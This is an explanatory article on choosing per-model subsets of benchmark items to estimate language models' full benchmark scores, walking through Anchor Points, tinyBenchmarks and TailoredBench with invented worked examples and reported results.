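# Per-model tailored benchmarks: choosing a separate test set for each AI model

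## What a per-model test set is and why anyone builds one

A benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do and to rank them. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has about 14,000 items in 57 subjects. A per-model test set is a small selection of a benchmark's items, chosen for one model, that an evaluator uses to estimate that model's score on the whole benchmark. Another model may get a different selection.

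Testing on fewer items saves compute. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of over 4,000 GPU hours for evaluating a single model on HELM, a large suite of tests from Stanford. Developers usually repeat the evaluation on saved versions of a model during training, and again for different prompts and settings. The reason to choose the items separately for each model is that a small set that represents the benchmark well for most models can misrepresent it badly for another.

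To tailor a test set to a model, the evaluator selects from existing questions rather than writing new ones. The goal is still to estimate the model's ordinary score on the full benchmark.

### The terms, on an invented example

Suppose a benchmark has five items. Models A to E, the source models, have already answered all of them, and the table of their results is the response matrix. The new models, X, Y and Z, are the target models. A real evaluator would see only some of the target models' answers, but the table below gives them all (1 for right, 0 for wrong) so that the estimates are easy to check.

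| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Full score | Estimate from items 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | |
| Source B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | |
| Source C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% | |
| Source D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | |
| Source E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% | |
| Target X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Target Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 100% |
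| Target Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

Four of the five source models get the same result on item 2 as on item 1, and the same on item 4 as on item 3. So the evaluator drops items 2 and 4 and counts items 1 and 3 double. Items 1, 3 and 5 are a coreset, a small set of items that represents the whole benchmark. Since every target model is tested on the same three, they are also a fixed subset.

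The estimate is exact for X and Z but 40 points too high for Y. The mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between estimated and true values, is therefore (0 + 40 + 0) / 3, or about 13 percentage points of accuracy. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The true order is X, Y, Z and the estimated order is Y, X, Z. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one pair swaps, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if every estimate were ten points too high, the MAE would be 10 points but tau would still be 1.

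Y closely resembles source model E, and the evaluator could have found that out from items 1, 3 and 5, where Y's answers match E's and no other source model's. In E's record, items 2 and 4 group together, apart from the rest. Testing Y on item 2, which it gets wrong, would therefore suggest that it gets item 4 wrong too, giving an estimate of 60%, which is correct. Saving one item in five is hardly worth the trouble, but benchmarks have thousands of items.

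### Fixed subsets came first

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, began by examining redundancy in existing tests. They ran 87 combinations of model and prompt on six language-classification tasks and recorded the probability that each gave to the correct answer on each item. For many pairs of items, these probabilities rose and fell together from model to model, so testing a new model on both items adds little information.

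Their method turns this into a selection rule. For every pair of items, the evaluator computes the correlation of those probabilities across the source models (after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1) and treats one minus the correlation as a distance. A clustering algorithm then picks a chosen number of items, the anchor points, so that the total distance from each item to its nearest anchor is as small as possible. Each anchor stands for the group of items around it. The target model answers only the anchors, and its score is a weighted average:

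score = Σ (items in group *i* / items in the benchmark) × (probability the target model gives to the correct answer on anchor *i*)

In the main test of this score, Vivek and colleagues used ten randomly chosen source models and ranked the other 77. Kendall's tau averaged 0.61 across the six tasks and test sizes from 1 to 30 items, compared with 0.53 for items drawn at random. They designed the weighted score to rank models, not to estimate their accuracy. Its advantage also shrinks as the test set grows. The correlation levels off as the set approaches 100 items, and random selection can do better with large sets.

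The groups are based on the models' results rather than the questions' wording, and grouping by wording can give quite different groups. Of the six MMLU subjects that Vivek and colleagues mapped, high-school physics and college physics shared the most vocabulary, but their questions were often not close together when mapped by the models' results.

In early 2024 Polo and colleagues carried the idea over to larger and more varied benchmarks. One of their versions simply groups items by which source models got them right. Another describes each item by a few numbers from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from a test taker's ability and an item's properties, and groups items by those. They then improved the estimate by mixing two ingredients:

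estimate = λ × (weighted score on the tested items) + (1 − λ) × (IRT-based score)

The IRT-based score keeps the target model's answers on tested items and uses a predicted probability for each untested item. The weight is λ = b² / (b² + v), where b is the typical bias of the IRT-based score and v is the variance of the weighted score. As more items are tested, v shrinks, so the result depends more on the answers and less on the predictions.

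Polo and colleagues used 100 MMLU items to estimate models' accuracy on all of the roughly 14,000, with an average error of about two percentage points. They had results for 395 models and used three quarters as source models and the rest as targets. In a random split, the error was at most four points for nearly every target. The average error was also about two points when the targets were the newest models, which is closer to how people would use such a test. Polo and colleagues published the 100-item selections, and an evaluator can download one and use it on any model.

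### Where the fixed subset can go wrong

Both methods assume that a new model's errors follow the pattern of earlier models' errors. If the source models tend to get two items both right or both wrong, the target model must do the same, or its answer on one won't help predict its answer on the other. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, call the relevant property prediction consistency, the degree to which two models succeed and fail on the same items. Their paper introduced TailoredBench, which chooses a separate set of items for each target model.

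Both earlier teams reported this weakness. Vivek and colleagues found that their predictions fitted some target models poorly, and said they had no theory for choosing source models. Polo and colleagues tested for it on 40 models that developers had specialised for fields such as code, biology and finance. On these, the subset based on right and wrong answers gave clearly worse estimates of MMLU accuracy, while the IRT-based subset's estimates were only slightly worse. So how much the estimates worsen depends partly on how a method describes the items, not only on how unusual the new model is.

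Yuan and colleagues measured the mismatch on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference. They described each item by the source models' results on it, grouped the items, and took the item at the centre of each group as its representative. The average distance from an item to its representative was 10.09. When they described the same items by the target models' results, the average distance to the same representatives rose about 24%, to 12.48.

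Some of that increase was inevitable, because clustering minimizes the distances on the source models' data, so almost any new set of models would look worse. The figures support the claim that the representatives fit new models less well. But the distance isn't in units of accuracy, so a 24% rise could accompany a large or small error in the estimated score. Measuring the loss of accuracy requires comparing the estimates directly.

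There is also good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't quite measure prediction consistency, but they make the assumption behind fixed subsets look reasonable as a starting point.

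However, some models' errors are more alike than others'. Models gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also did so, even when they came from different developers. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. If some source models predict a given target's results much better than others do, it makes sense to find them and give them more weight.

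Finding them may not take many questions. Vivek and colleagues had tried something similar as a baseline. They ran a target model on ten random items, found the source model with the most similar answers, and used that model's answers to predict the target's answers on the remaining items. These predictions were correct 79% of the time on average. Choosing the source model by comparing answers on every item in the benchmark raised this only to 81%.

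### The choices open to an evaluator

The simplest choice is a random sample. It needs no response matrix and no assumptions about earlier models, and the plain average of the answers is an unbiased but noisy estimate of accuracy. For a model whose true accuracy is *p*, the standard error with *n* right-or-wrong items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% accuracy, that is 5 percentage points with 100 items and about 9 with 30. Drawing equal numbers of items from each subject can reduce the noise somewhat. A more complex method is worthwhile only if it reduces the error enough to justify the work of preparing it.

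A fixed subset takes work to build but is easy to use, because every model answers the same items and the evaluator can run them all at once. It also doesn't have to depend on results from earlier models. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) select items using only the prompts and their labels. Their method avoids the assumption about shared errors, but it assumes instead that the text of the items shows well enough which of them test the same thing. The physics questions in MMLU are a reason for some caution about that assumption.

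In two-stage tailoring, every target model first answers the same short set of probe items. The evaluator uses a model's answers to find the source models most like it, then chooses one more batch of items for that model. TailoredBench works this way, with ten probe items and usually 20 to 40 items in total.

Item-by-item selection goes further by choosing each item based on the model's answers so far. The standard form is computerised adaptive testing, which has long been used in exams for people. Polo and colleagues tried a version on MMLU and got better estimates than from their fixed subset, but their program took more than five minutes to run, and they left it as a preliminary result.

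*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation of language models, separates the last two approaches, although both could be called "adaptive". It classifies them by whether answers from the main part of the test can change what comes later. In TailoredBench they cannot, because the batch is settled once the probe is over, so the survey files it under "target-conditioned compression". Methods that keep adjusting go under "adaptive item selection". The survey counts 15 papers of the first kind and 21 of the second, compared with 26 that use earlier models' results to prepare a selection in advance. Of the 15, TailoredBench is the only one that the survey's catalogue lists as saving runs on benchmark items. The others save human labels, calls to an automated judge, or pairwise comparisons.

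In practice, an evaluator can run a settled batch in parallel, while an item-by-item test has to wait for each answer, or each small group of answers, before going on. The statistical difference is smaller, because both approaches need further calculation to estimate the full score from the answers. Ling and colleagues point out that even in a settled batch, the probe has already influenced which items the model gets, so the plain average of its answers is not an unbiased estimate of that score.

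Adaptive tests usually estimate the model's ability, its position on a single scale from weak to strong, and choose items that are informative at that level. TailoredBench instead fits the test to the model's pattern of errors, using source models that succeed and fail on the same items. In the invented table, source models B and E both score 60%, but B gets item 2 right and item 3 wrong, and E does the reverse. If all five items were equally hard and equally informative, a single ability scale would put B and E in the same place. A method that compares patterns can use the difference between them, provided that some source model shares the tested model's pattern.

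## How TailoredBench builds a test set for one model

Yuan and colleagues call TailoredBench's shared probe the G-set (G for global). A target's native source models are the source models whose answers on the G-set are closest to its own, and their results determine which further items the target gets. These items and the G-set together form the N-set (N for native). To estimate the full score, the evaluator combines the target's answers on the N-set with the native source models' results on the rest of the benchmark.

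Each step involves only counting, averaging and clustering, so a reader can work through a small case by hand. The invented table below covers six new source models, A to F, and two new target models, X and Y, on a benchmark of eight items. The G-set has three items and each N-set has four.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Item 7 | Item 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
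| Source A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Source B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

X's true score is 5 out of 8 (62.5%), and Y's is 3 out of 8 (37.5%). As in the earlier example, the evaluator sees only part of the target models' rows.

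### Choosing the probe

At the start the evaluator knows nothing about the target models, so the G-set has to represent the benchmark reasonably well for all of them. TailoredBench describes each item by the list of the source models' results on it, which is a column of the table. A result can be 1 or 0, or it can be the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The distance between two items *i* and *j* is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences between their lists:

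distance(*i*, *j*) = Σ |result of *s* on *i* − result of *s* on *j*|, over all source models *s*

When results are scored as right or wrong, the distance between two items is the number of source models that got one right and the other wrong. Items 1 and 2 have a distance of 3 because source models A, B and D each got only one of them right.

The evaluator then picks the G-set by K-medoids, the clustering method that Vivek and colleagues used to find anchor points. It chooses the items, called medoids, that give the lowest total distance from each item to its nearest medoid. A medoid is always a real item, not an average of several, so the evaluator can run a model on it. In the example, the best three medoids are items 1, 2 and 3. Items 4, 5 and 6 are nearest to item 2, at distances of 1, 2 and 2. Items 7 and 8 are nearest to item 3, at distances of 1 and 2. No other item is nearest to item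 1. The total distance is 8, and every other choice of three items gives at least 9.

The main difference from the anchor-point method so far is that TailoredBench uses Manhattan distance instead of correlation. Correlation ignores how hard an item is. Suppose three source models give the correct option probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one item, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on another. The two lists correlate perfectly, so their plain correlation distance is zero, but their Manhattan distance is 1.8. The first item could replace the second for ranking models, but it would give a poor estimate of their accuracy. Correlation is also undefined for an item that every source model gets right, because the results don't vary. Yuan and colleagues instead object that correlation assumes a linear relationship, which right-or-wrong results may not follow.

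They tested this and most of the other design choices on five benchmarks, with 30 items per target model. For HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (science questions), they used the probability of the correct option as the result, so the final score is an average probability. They used right-or-wrong results for GSM8K (school mathematics), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and POPE (whether a model that takes images reports objects that aren't there).

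Manhattan distance gave an average Kendall's tau of 0.740 and an MAE of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 0.736 and 2.8 for cosine distance and 0.720 and 3.2 for correlation distance. Cosine's tau was higher than Manhattan's on HellaSwag, Winogrande and POPE, and its average tau would also have been higher without GSM8K. These results are a good reason to avoid correlation distance with right-or-wrong data, but only a weak reason to prefer Manhattan to cosine.

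The size of the G-set also has little effect on average. Yuan and colleagues kept the N-set at 30 items and tried G-sets of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Ten was best on average, but tau ranged only from 0.731 to 0.740 and the MAE from 2.7 to 3.0 points. A very small G-set can lead to the wrong choice of native source models, and a very large one leaves few items to tailor. Ten items gave the lowest MAE, or tied for it, on all five benchmarks, but did not always give the highest tau. On Winogrande, tau was 0.604 with ten items and 0.638 with 25.

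### Finding the native source models

Each target model now answers the G-set. X gets items 1 and 3 right and item 2 wrong, and Y does the opposite. The evaluator again measures Manhattan distance, this time between models instead of items, by counting the G-set items on which each source model's result differs from the target's.

| Distance on the G-set | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
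| From X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| From Y | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The next question is how many source models to keep. TailoredBench answers it in two steps. First, the evaluator averages the distance over every pair of models in the run, source and target alike:

average distance = Σ distance(*a*, *b*) / number of pairs, over all pairs of models *a* and *b*

The example has eight models, which make 28 pairs. On item 1, four models are right and four are wrong, so 4 × 4 = 16 pairs disagree. On items 2 and 3 the split is three to five, so 15 pairs disagree on each. The average distance is (16 + 15 + 15) / 28, or 1.64.

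Second, the evaluator counts how many source models are closer to each target model than this average. The mean of these counts, rounded down, is the standard count, and every target model gets that many native source models, starting with the nearest. X has three source models closer than 1.64 (A, B and C), and Y also has three (D, E and F). The standard count is therefore 3, and each target model gets its three as native source models.

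When each answer is scored right or wrong, distances on a ten-item probe are whole numbers from 0 to 10, so in practice several source models will often tie for the last available place. Yuan and colleagues don't describe a rule for choosing among them.

This procedure balances the number of native source models against their similarity to the target, since both improve the estimates. Yuan and colleagues varied each separately. When they used more source models of equal similarity, the estimates improved, because a longer list of results describes each item more reliably. When they kept the number the same but moved from the most similar fifth of the source models to less similar ones, Kendall's tau on GSM8K fell sharply. In practice, adding source models means including less similar ones. On GSM8K, tau rose and then fell as the number grew, and the automatic rule gave 40, close to the best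 value. It gave 45 for ARC, 40 for HellaSwag, 35 for POPE and 33 for Winogrande.

Vivek and colleagues advised drawing the source models for a fixed subset from several model families. Variety helps because a fixed subset has to suit every target. TailoredBench also benefits from a varied pool, but it then narrows the pool to a set of native source models for each target. On GSM8K, with similar numbers of Llama and Mistral models available, Mistral targets had on average 7.6 Mistral models and 3.0 Llama models among their native source models. Llama targets had only slightly more Llama models than Mistral models, with averages of 6.4 and 5.5.

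It is less clear why every target should have the same number of native source models. Yuan and colleagues argue that this keeps the results stable. They compared the standard version with a flexible one that treats the standard count as a minimum and adds any other source model closer than the average distance. The flexible version had a better tau on GSM8K and POPE and a slightly worse one on the other three benchmarks. Its average tau across all five was 0.744, against 0.740 for the standard version, and the MAE was the same, so an evaluator could reasonably use either.

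Narrowing the pool of source models works only if the pool is large enough to begin with. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the TailoredBench paper, tested the method with only ten source models. On GSM8K, TailoredBench's MAE was 7.7 points of accuracy with either 20 or 50 items, while the error of plain random sampling fell from 6.0 points with 20 items to 3.7 with 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute TailoredBench's result to the filtering step, which leaves even fewer source models to describe the items. They didn't test that explanation separately, but it fits the lack of improvement from additional items.

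### Extending the probe to a full test

The evaluator now describes the items again, using only the target's native source models. For X, the evaluator keeps only the rows for A, B and C, which changes the distances between items.

| Item | Results of A, B and C | Nearest G-set item for X | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
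| 5 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

The distance between items 5 and 6 was 2 when measured across all six source models, but A, B and C each have identical results on both items. X's result on one should therefore help predict its result on the other.

A modified version of K-medoids chooses the additional items. It works as follows:

1. The G-set items become medoids, and they stay medoids throughout.
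2. The evaluator adds randomly chosen items as further medoids until the set reaches its planned size.
3. Every item in the benchmark joins the group of its nearest medoid.
4. In each group whose medoid is not from the G-set, the item with the smallest total distance to the rest of the group becomes the new medoid.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the medoids stop changing or the procedure reaches a maximum number of rounds.

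X needs one more item. With the G-set alone, the distances in the table add up to 3. Adding item 5 reduces the total to 1, because items 5 and 6 then both have a medoid at distance zero. Item 6 would do equally well, but all such ties in this example go to the lower-numbered item. X's N-set is therefore items 1, 2, 3 and 5.

For Y, the relevant rows are D, E and F. In these rows, items 4 and 7 are identical to item 3, item 6 is identical to item 1, and item 5 is 1 away from item 2. The G-set represents item 8 worst, at 2 away from both item 1 and item 3. Adding item 8 gives the lowest total, so Y's N-set is items 1, 2, 3 and 8.

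These are the best possible choices, but the procedure doesn't always find them. If the random starting item for X is item 7, no other item joins its group under the example's rule for ties, so item 7 remains the medoid and the total distance is 2 instead of 1. Groups in a real benchmark are larger, so each medoid has more items it could move to, but this kind of clustering can still miss the best solution. Two runs on the same target model can therefore produce different tests. Yuan and colleagues averaged their results over 100 randomised trials, whereas someone evaluating a model would normally build one test. The evaluator can try several random starts and keep the one with the lowest total distance, without running the target model again. The example assumes that the evaluator has done this.

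Another way to reduce the variation is to avoid random starts. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) start with the question that is most informative about the source models' overall scores. They then add questions one at a time, favouring informative ones that overlap little with those already chosen. Across different random seeds and source models, their method chose the same questions more consistently than competing methods, many of which use clustering. They studied only fixed subsets, but an evaluator could build a tailored set in a similar way.

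Ties between items also make the selection more arbitrary. Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) point out that many items can have identical source results when there are few source models or the results are only right or wrong. The target model may still get one of these items right and another wrong. For that reason their method, *BayesAME*, which adds items until its estimate for the target is precise enough, normally chooses the items that should reduce uncertainty most, but switches to random selection when the source results contain many duplicates. TailoredBench uses the same clustering whether or not there are many duplicates.

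Keeping the G-set items as medoids is mainly a way to save money. They are not the best medoids for any particular target, because the evaluator chose them before knowing anything about it. But the target has already answered them. Yuan and colleagues compared the standard design with one in which all the medoids could move:

| Design | Items the target answers | Kendall's tau | MAE (points of accuracy) |
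|---|---|---|---|
| 10 G-set items kept, 20 added | 30 | 0.740 | 2.7 |
| 10 G-set items as probe only, 20 new medoids | 30 | 0.719 | 3.1 |
| 10 G-set items as probe only, 30 new medoids | 40 | 0.745 | 2.7 |

For the same 30 answers, keeping the G-set is clearly better. Letting all 30 medoids move requires ten more answers and raises tau by only 0.005.

This small difference and the results for different G-set sizes raise the question of how much of the method's accuracy comes from tailoring the items. With a G-set of 25 and an N-set of 30, only five items differ from one target to the next, yet the average tau was just 0.009 lower than with 20 tailored items. Even then, each target had its own native source models, which determined how the items were grouped and how the evaluator filled in the missing results. Perhaps their use accounts for more of the benefit than the choice of items does.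 One test would be to give every target the same 30 items and tailor only the grouping and the estimate, but the largest G-set Yuan and colleagues tried had 25 items. If that approach worked nearly as well, evaluators could keep most of the benefit of tailoring while giving every model the same questions.

### Estimating the full score

Once the target has answered its N-set, the evaluator could simply weight each result by group size, as with anchor points, which assumes the same result throughout the group. But items in the same group can differ in difficulty, and the native source models' results show by how much. TailoredBench uses them to adjust the estimate for each untested item *j* in the group of a tested item *i*. This is the scaling correction, which the paper calls calibrated estimation:

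estimate for *j* = (target's result on *i* + 0.5) × (native average on *j* + 0.5) / (native average on *i* + 0.5) − 0.5

The native average is the mean result of the native source models on an item. TailoredBench estimates the target's score on the whole benchmark by taking the mean over all items, using the target's actual results on tested items and its estimated results on the others.

Suppose the native source models average 0.8 on the tested item and 0.5 on a similar one. The scaling factor is (0.5 + 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.77. If the target gets the tested item right, the estimate for the similar item is 1.5 × 0.77 − 0.5 = 0.65. If it gets the tested item wrong, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.77 − 0.5 = −0.12.

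A negative estimate can't be a probability of success, but the arithmetic is correct. If the target has the same 0.8 chance as the native source models of getting the tested item right, the estimate for the similar item averages 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × (−0.12), or 0.5, which is the native average for that item. The published formula doesn't clip estimates to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping would do some harm here, because replacing −0.12 with 0 would raise the average to 0.52, and similar small errors across many items could push up the whole score. Without any correction, the average would be 0.8, which is much too high.

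The same cancellation happens whatever the two native averages are, and would also happen with a constant other than 0.5. Yuan and colleagues add the 0.5 to avoid dividing by zero when no native source model gets the tested item right. The constant also affects how far a single answer moves the estimate. Without it, the two estimates above would be 0.63 and 0. With a very large constant, the formula would come close to subtracting the 0.3 difference in difficulty from the target's result, which gives 0.7 and −0.3.

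An estimate can in principle be as low as −0.33 or as high as 4. It reaches 4 only if every native source model fails the tested item and passes the other one, and clustering should rarely put two such items in the same group. Manhattan distance helps because the difference between two items' native averages is at most their distance divided by the number of native source models, so the correction is small for items that are close together.

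In the example, X gets items 1, 3 and 5 right and item 2 wrong. Items 4, 6 and 8 have the same native averages as their medoids, so the correction doesn't change their estimates, which are 0, 1 and 1. Item 7 is in item 3's group. Its native average is 0.67, compared with 1 for item 3, so the scaling factor is 1.17 / 1.5, or 0.78, and the estimate is 1.5 × 0.78 − 0.5 = 0.67. The estimated total is 5.67 out of 8, or 70.8%. Without the correction it would be 75%, which is further from the true score of 62.5%.

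The correction is meant to be right on average but can't be right for every model, and it makes the estimate for Y worse. Y gets items 2 and 8 right and items 1 and 3 wrong. Item 5 is in item 2's group, and the native source models average 1 on item 5 but 0.67 on item 2. The estimate for item 5 is therefore 1.43, which is more than a model can score on one item. The estimates for items 4, 6 and 7 are 0. The total is 3.43 out of 8, or 42.9%. The uncorrected estimate would have been 37.5%, which is Y's actual score.

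The results on real benchmarks are also mixed:

| Benchmark | MAE without correction | MAE with correction | Tau without correction | Tau with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.748 | 0.756 |
| HellaSwag | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Winogrande | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.588 | 0.604 |
| POPE | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.531 | 0.562 |

On average, the correction reduced the MAE from 3.0 to 2.7 points and raised tau from 0.724 to 0.740. About three quarters of the net reduction in MAE came from POPE. The rankings improved on every benchmark, though sometimes only barely, but the MAE became slightly worse on ARC and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks for which Yuan and colleagues used probabilities. A probability of 0.6 on the tested item already gives a more moderate estimate for its neighbours than a 1 would, so there may be less for the correction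 to fix, but this is a guess based on only two benchmarks. An evaluator who has probabilities and cares mainly about accuracy could try the method with and without the correction on some of the source models, whose true scores are known, before choosing.

### How the other models in the run affect the test

The average distance includes every target model in the run, and the standard count is a mean over all of them. A model's test can therefore depend on which other models the evaluator tests at the same time.

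Suppose the evaluator tests X alongside model Z instead of Y. Z gets item 1 wrong and items 2 and 3 right. The average distance falls from 1.64 to 1.54, but X still has three source models closer than that. Z has only two, C and D. The mean of 3 and 2 is 2.5, which rounds down to 2, so X keeps only A and B as its native source models.

For A and B, items 4, 5 and 6 are identical to item 2, and item 8 is identical to items 1 and 3. Item 7 is the only item that the G-set doesn't match, so it replaces item 5 as X's fourth item. X gets it wrong. The estimates for items 4, 5 and 6 are 0 and the estimate for item 8 is 1, so X's estimated score is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, compared with 70.8% when the evaluator tested it with Y. X hasn't changed, and it gave the same answers to the probe both times.

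The change is this large because the example is tiny. With 40 native source models, gaining or losing one changes only one entry in the list, and most of the groups should stay much the same. The average distance also changes little when there are many source models. If a run has 100 source models and one target, adding a second target contributes only about 2% of the pairs. The standard count is more sensitive because it is a mean over the target models alone, so the second target would make up half of it. The effect is therefore likely to be greatest when an evaluator tests just a few models at a time, as developers commonly do when comparing two versions of a model.

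Every target model has to finish the G-set before the evaluator can choose the remaining items for any of them. If another model arrives later, adding it to the run could change the tests of models already evaluated, and leaving it out means calculating a separate count for it. The simplest solution is to calculate the average distance and the standard count once, perhaps by treating some of the source models as practice targets, and reuse both values for all later models. Recording the random seed and the rule for ties would make each test exactly reproducible.

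Information from other target models can be useful. BayesAME has a version for several targets that estimates how strongly their results are correlated, so that one model's answers can improve the estimate for another and both need fewer items. In TailoredBench, the other targets' answers affect only the average distance and the standard count, and are not used directly to estimate a model's score. Fixing those two values in advance would therefore lose little, and it would make each model's test independent of the others.

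## How accurate TailoredBench's estimates are

Yuan and colleagues compared TailoredBench with three other methods on the same five benchmarks they used to test its design. For each benchmark, they had complete results for 99 to 153 models, which they split at random into source and target models. Each target model answered 20 to 40 items, ten of them from the G-set. The results are again averages over 100 trials.

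The other methods were random sampling, Vivek and colleagues' Anchor Points, and Polo and colleagues' gp-IRT, which combines a weighted score with IRT predictions. All three used the same source and target models as TailoredBench.

In each pair below, the first number is the best result among these three methods, and the second is TailoredBench's. The MAE is in percentage points of accuracy, except on ARC and HellaSwag, where the score is the average probability of the correct option.

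| Benchmark | Items | Models | MAE, 20 items | MAE, 40 items | Tau, 20 items | Tau, 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 153 | 4.6 / 3.1 | 2.9 / 2.7 | 0.662 / 0.711 | 0.714 / 0.773 |
| HellaSwag | 6,000 | 139 | 6.0 / 2.0 | 3.2 / 1.7 | 0.860 / 0.900 | 0.898 / 0.918 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 150 | 5.5 / 3.5 | 3.4 / 2.9 | 0.811 / 0.852 | 0.858 / 0.878 |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 150 | 4.1 / 2.8 | 3.4 / 2.2 | 0.472 / 0.565 | 0.518 / 0.618 |
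| POPE | 5,127 | 99 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 0.488 / 0.521 | 0.556 / 0.574 |

TailoredBench did better in every comparison except on POPE with 40 items, where the MAE of Anchor Points was 0.1 points lower. It also did better in every comparison at the intermediate sizes of 25, 30 and 35 items.

No single rival achieved all of the first numbers, which makes this a demanding comparison in one respect. gp-IRT usually had the lowest MAE of the three, but it often ranked the models worse than random sampling did. Anchor Points usually ranked them better but had larger errors. These results fit the methods' aims. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) explains that Anchor Points is meant for ranking, while the IRT method selects items to predict accuracy.

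The table also shows roughly how many items TailoredBench saves. With 20 items, its MAE was lower than the best rival's with 40 on HellaSwag and Winogrande, nearly as low on ARC and GSM8K, and half a point higher on POPE.

### Where the 31.4% comes from

Yuan and colleagues report that TailoredBench reduces the MAE by an average of 31.4% compared with the best of the other methods. Summing the errors over all 25 combinations of benchmark and test size gives the same reduction, from 99.4 points for the lowest errors among the other methods to 68.2 for TailoredBench.

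The reduction is 60% on HellaSwag, 34% on Winogrande, 26% on ARC, 25% on GSM8K and 5% on POPE. Without HellaSwag, the overall reduction would be 23%. The reduction also shrinks as the test gets larger, from 38% with 20 items to 21% with 40.

HellaSwag is an unusual case because its scoring requires the probability that a model gives to each option, which many commercial services don't provide. Using probabilities may also put gp-IRT at a disadvantage because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, its underlying model supports only right-or-wrong results. So the 60% reduction may not hold for HellaSwag accuracy, which leaderboards normally report.

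Yuan and colleagues also ran a significance test over the 100 trials. Wherever TailoredBench did better, the p-value was below 0.05, so the advantage is unlikely to have come from lucky random choices within the procedure. But the trials for each benchmark all drew on the same pool of models, so the test doesn't measure how well the result would hold for other models.

### Ranking models that are close together

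Kendall's tau is easier to interpret when converted to the share of model pairs that a method orders correctly, which is (1 + tau) / 2 if there are no ties. With 40 items, TailoredBench ordered about 96% of pairs correctly on HellaSwag, 94% on GSM8K, 89% on ARC, 81% on Winogrande and 79% on POPE. Random guessing would get 50%.

TailoredBench's gains over the other methods look smaller on this scale. On Winogrande, the best of the other methods ordered 76% of pairs correctly, and TailoredBench got about five more pairs right in every hundred. On HellaSwag, GSM8K and POPE, the gain was about one pair in every hundred.

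The results for GSM8K and Winogrande come from the same 150 models. TailoredBench's MAE was lower on Winogrande (2.2 points, compared with 2.9), but it ranked the models much less accurately, probably because their true scores are closer together there. Each Winogrande question has two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about half of them right, and all the scores fall in the upper half of the scale. POPE's yes-or-no questions also have two possible answers, and its tau is low too.

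A low MAE is also less impressive when the models' scores fall in a narrow range. Giving every model the average score would produce a fairly small error on such a benchmark, but it wouldn't rank the models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues make a similar point about methods that pull predictions towards the average, and they warn against judging estimates by MAE alone.

An error of two or three points matters most when two models are nearly equal. Suppose one model's true score is a point higher than another's, and the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an average size of 2.5 points. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, and an evaluator would rank the models correctly only 59% of the time. This rises to 87% with a true gap of five points and 99% with a gap of ten. Under the same assumptions about errors, about one estimate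 in nine would be wrong by more than five points.

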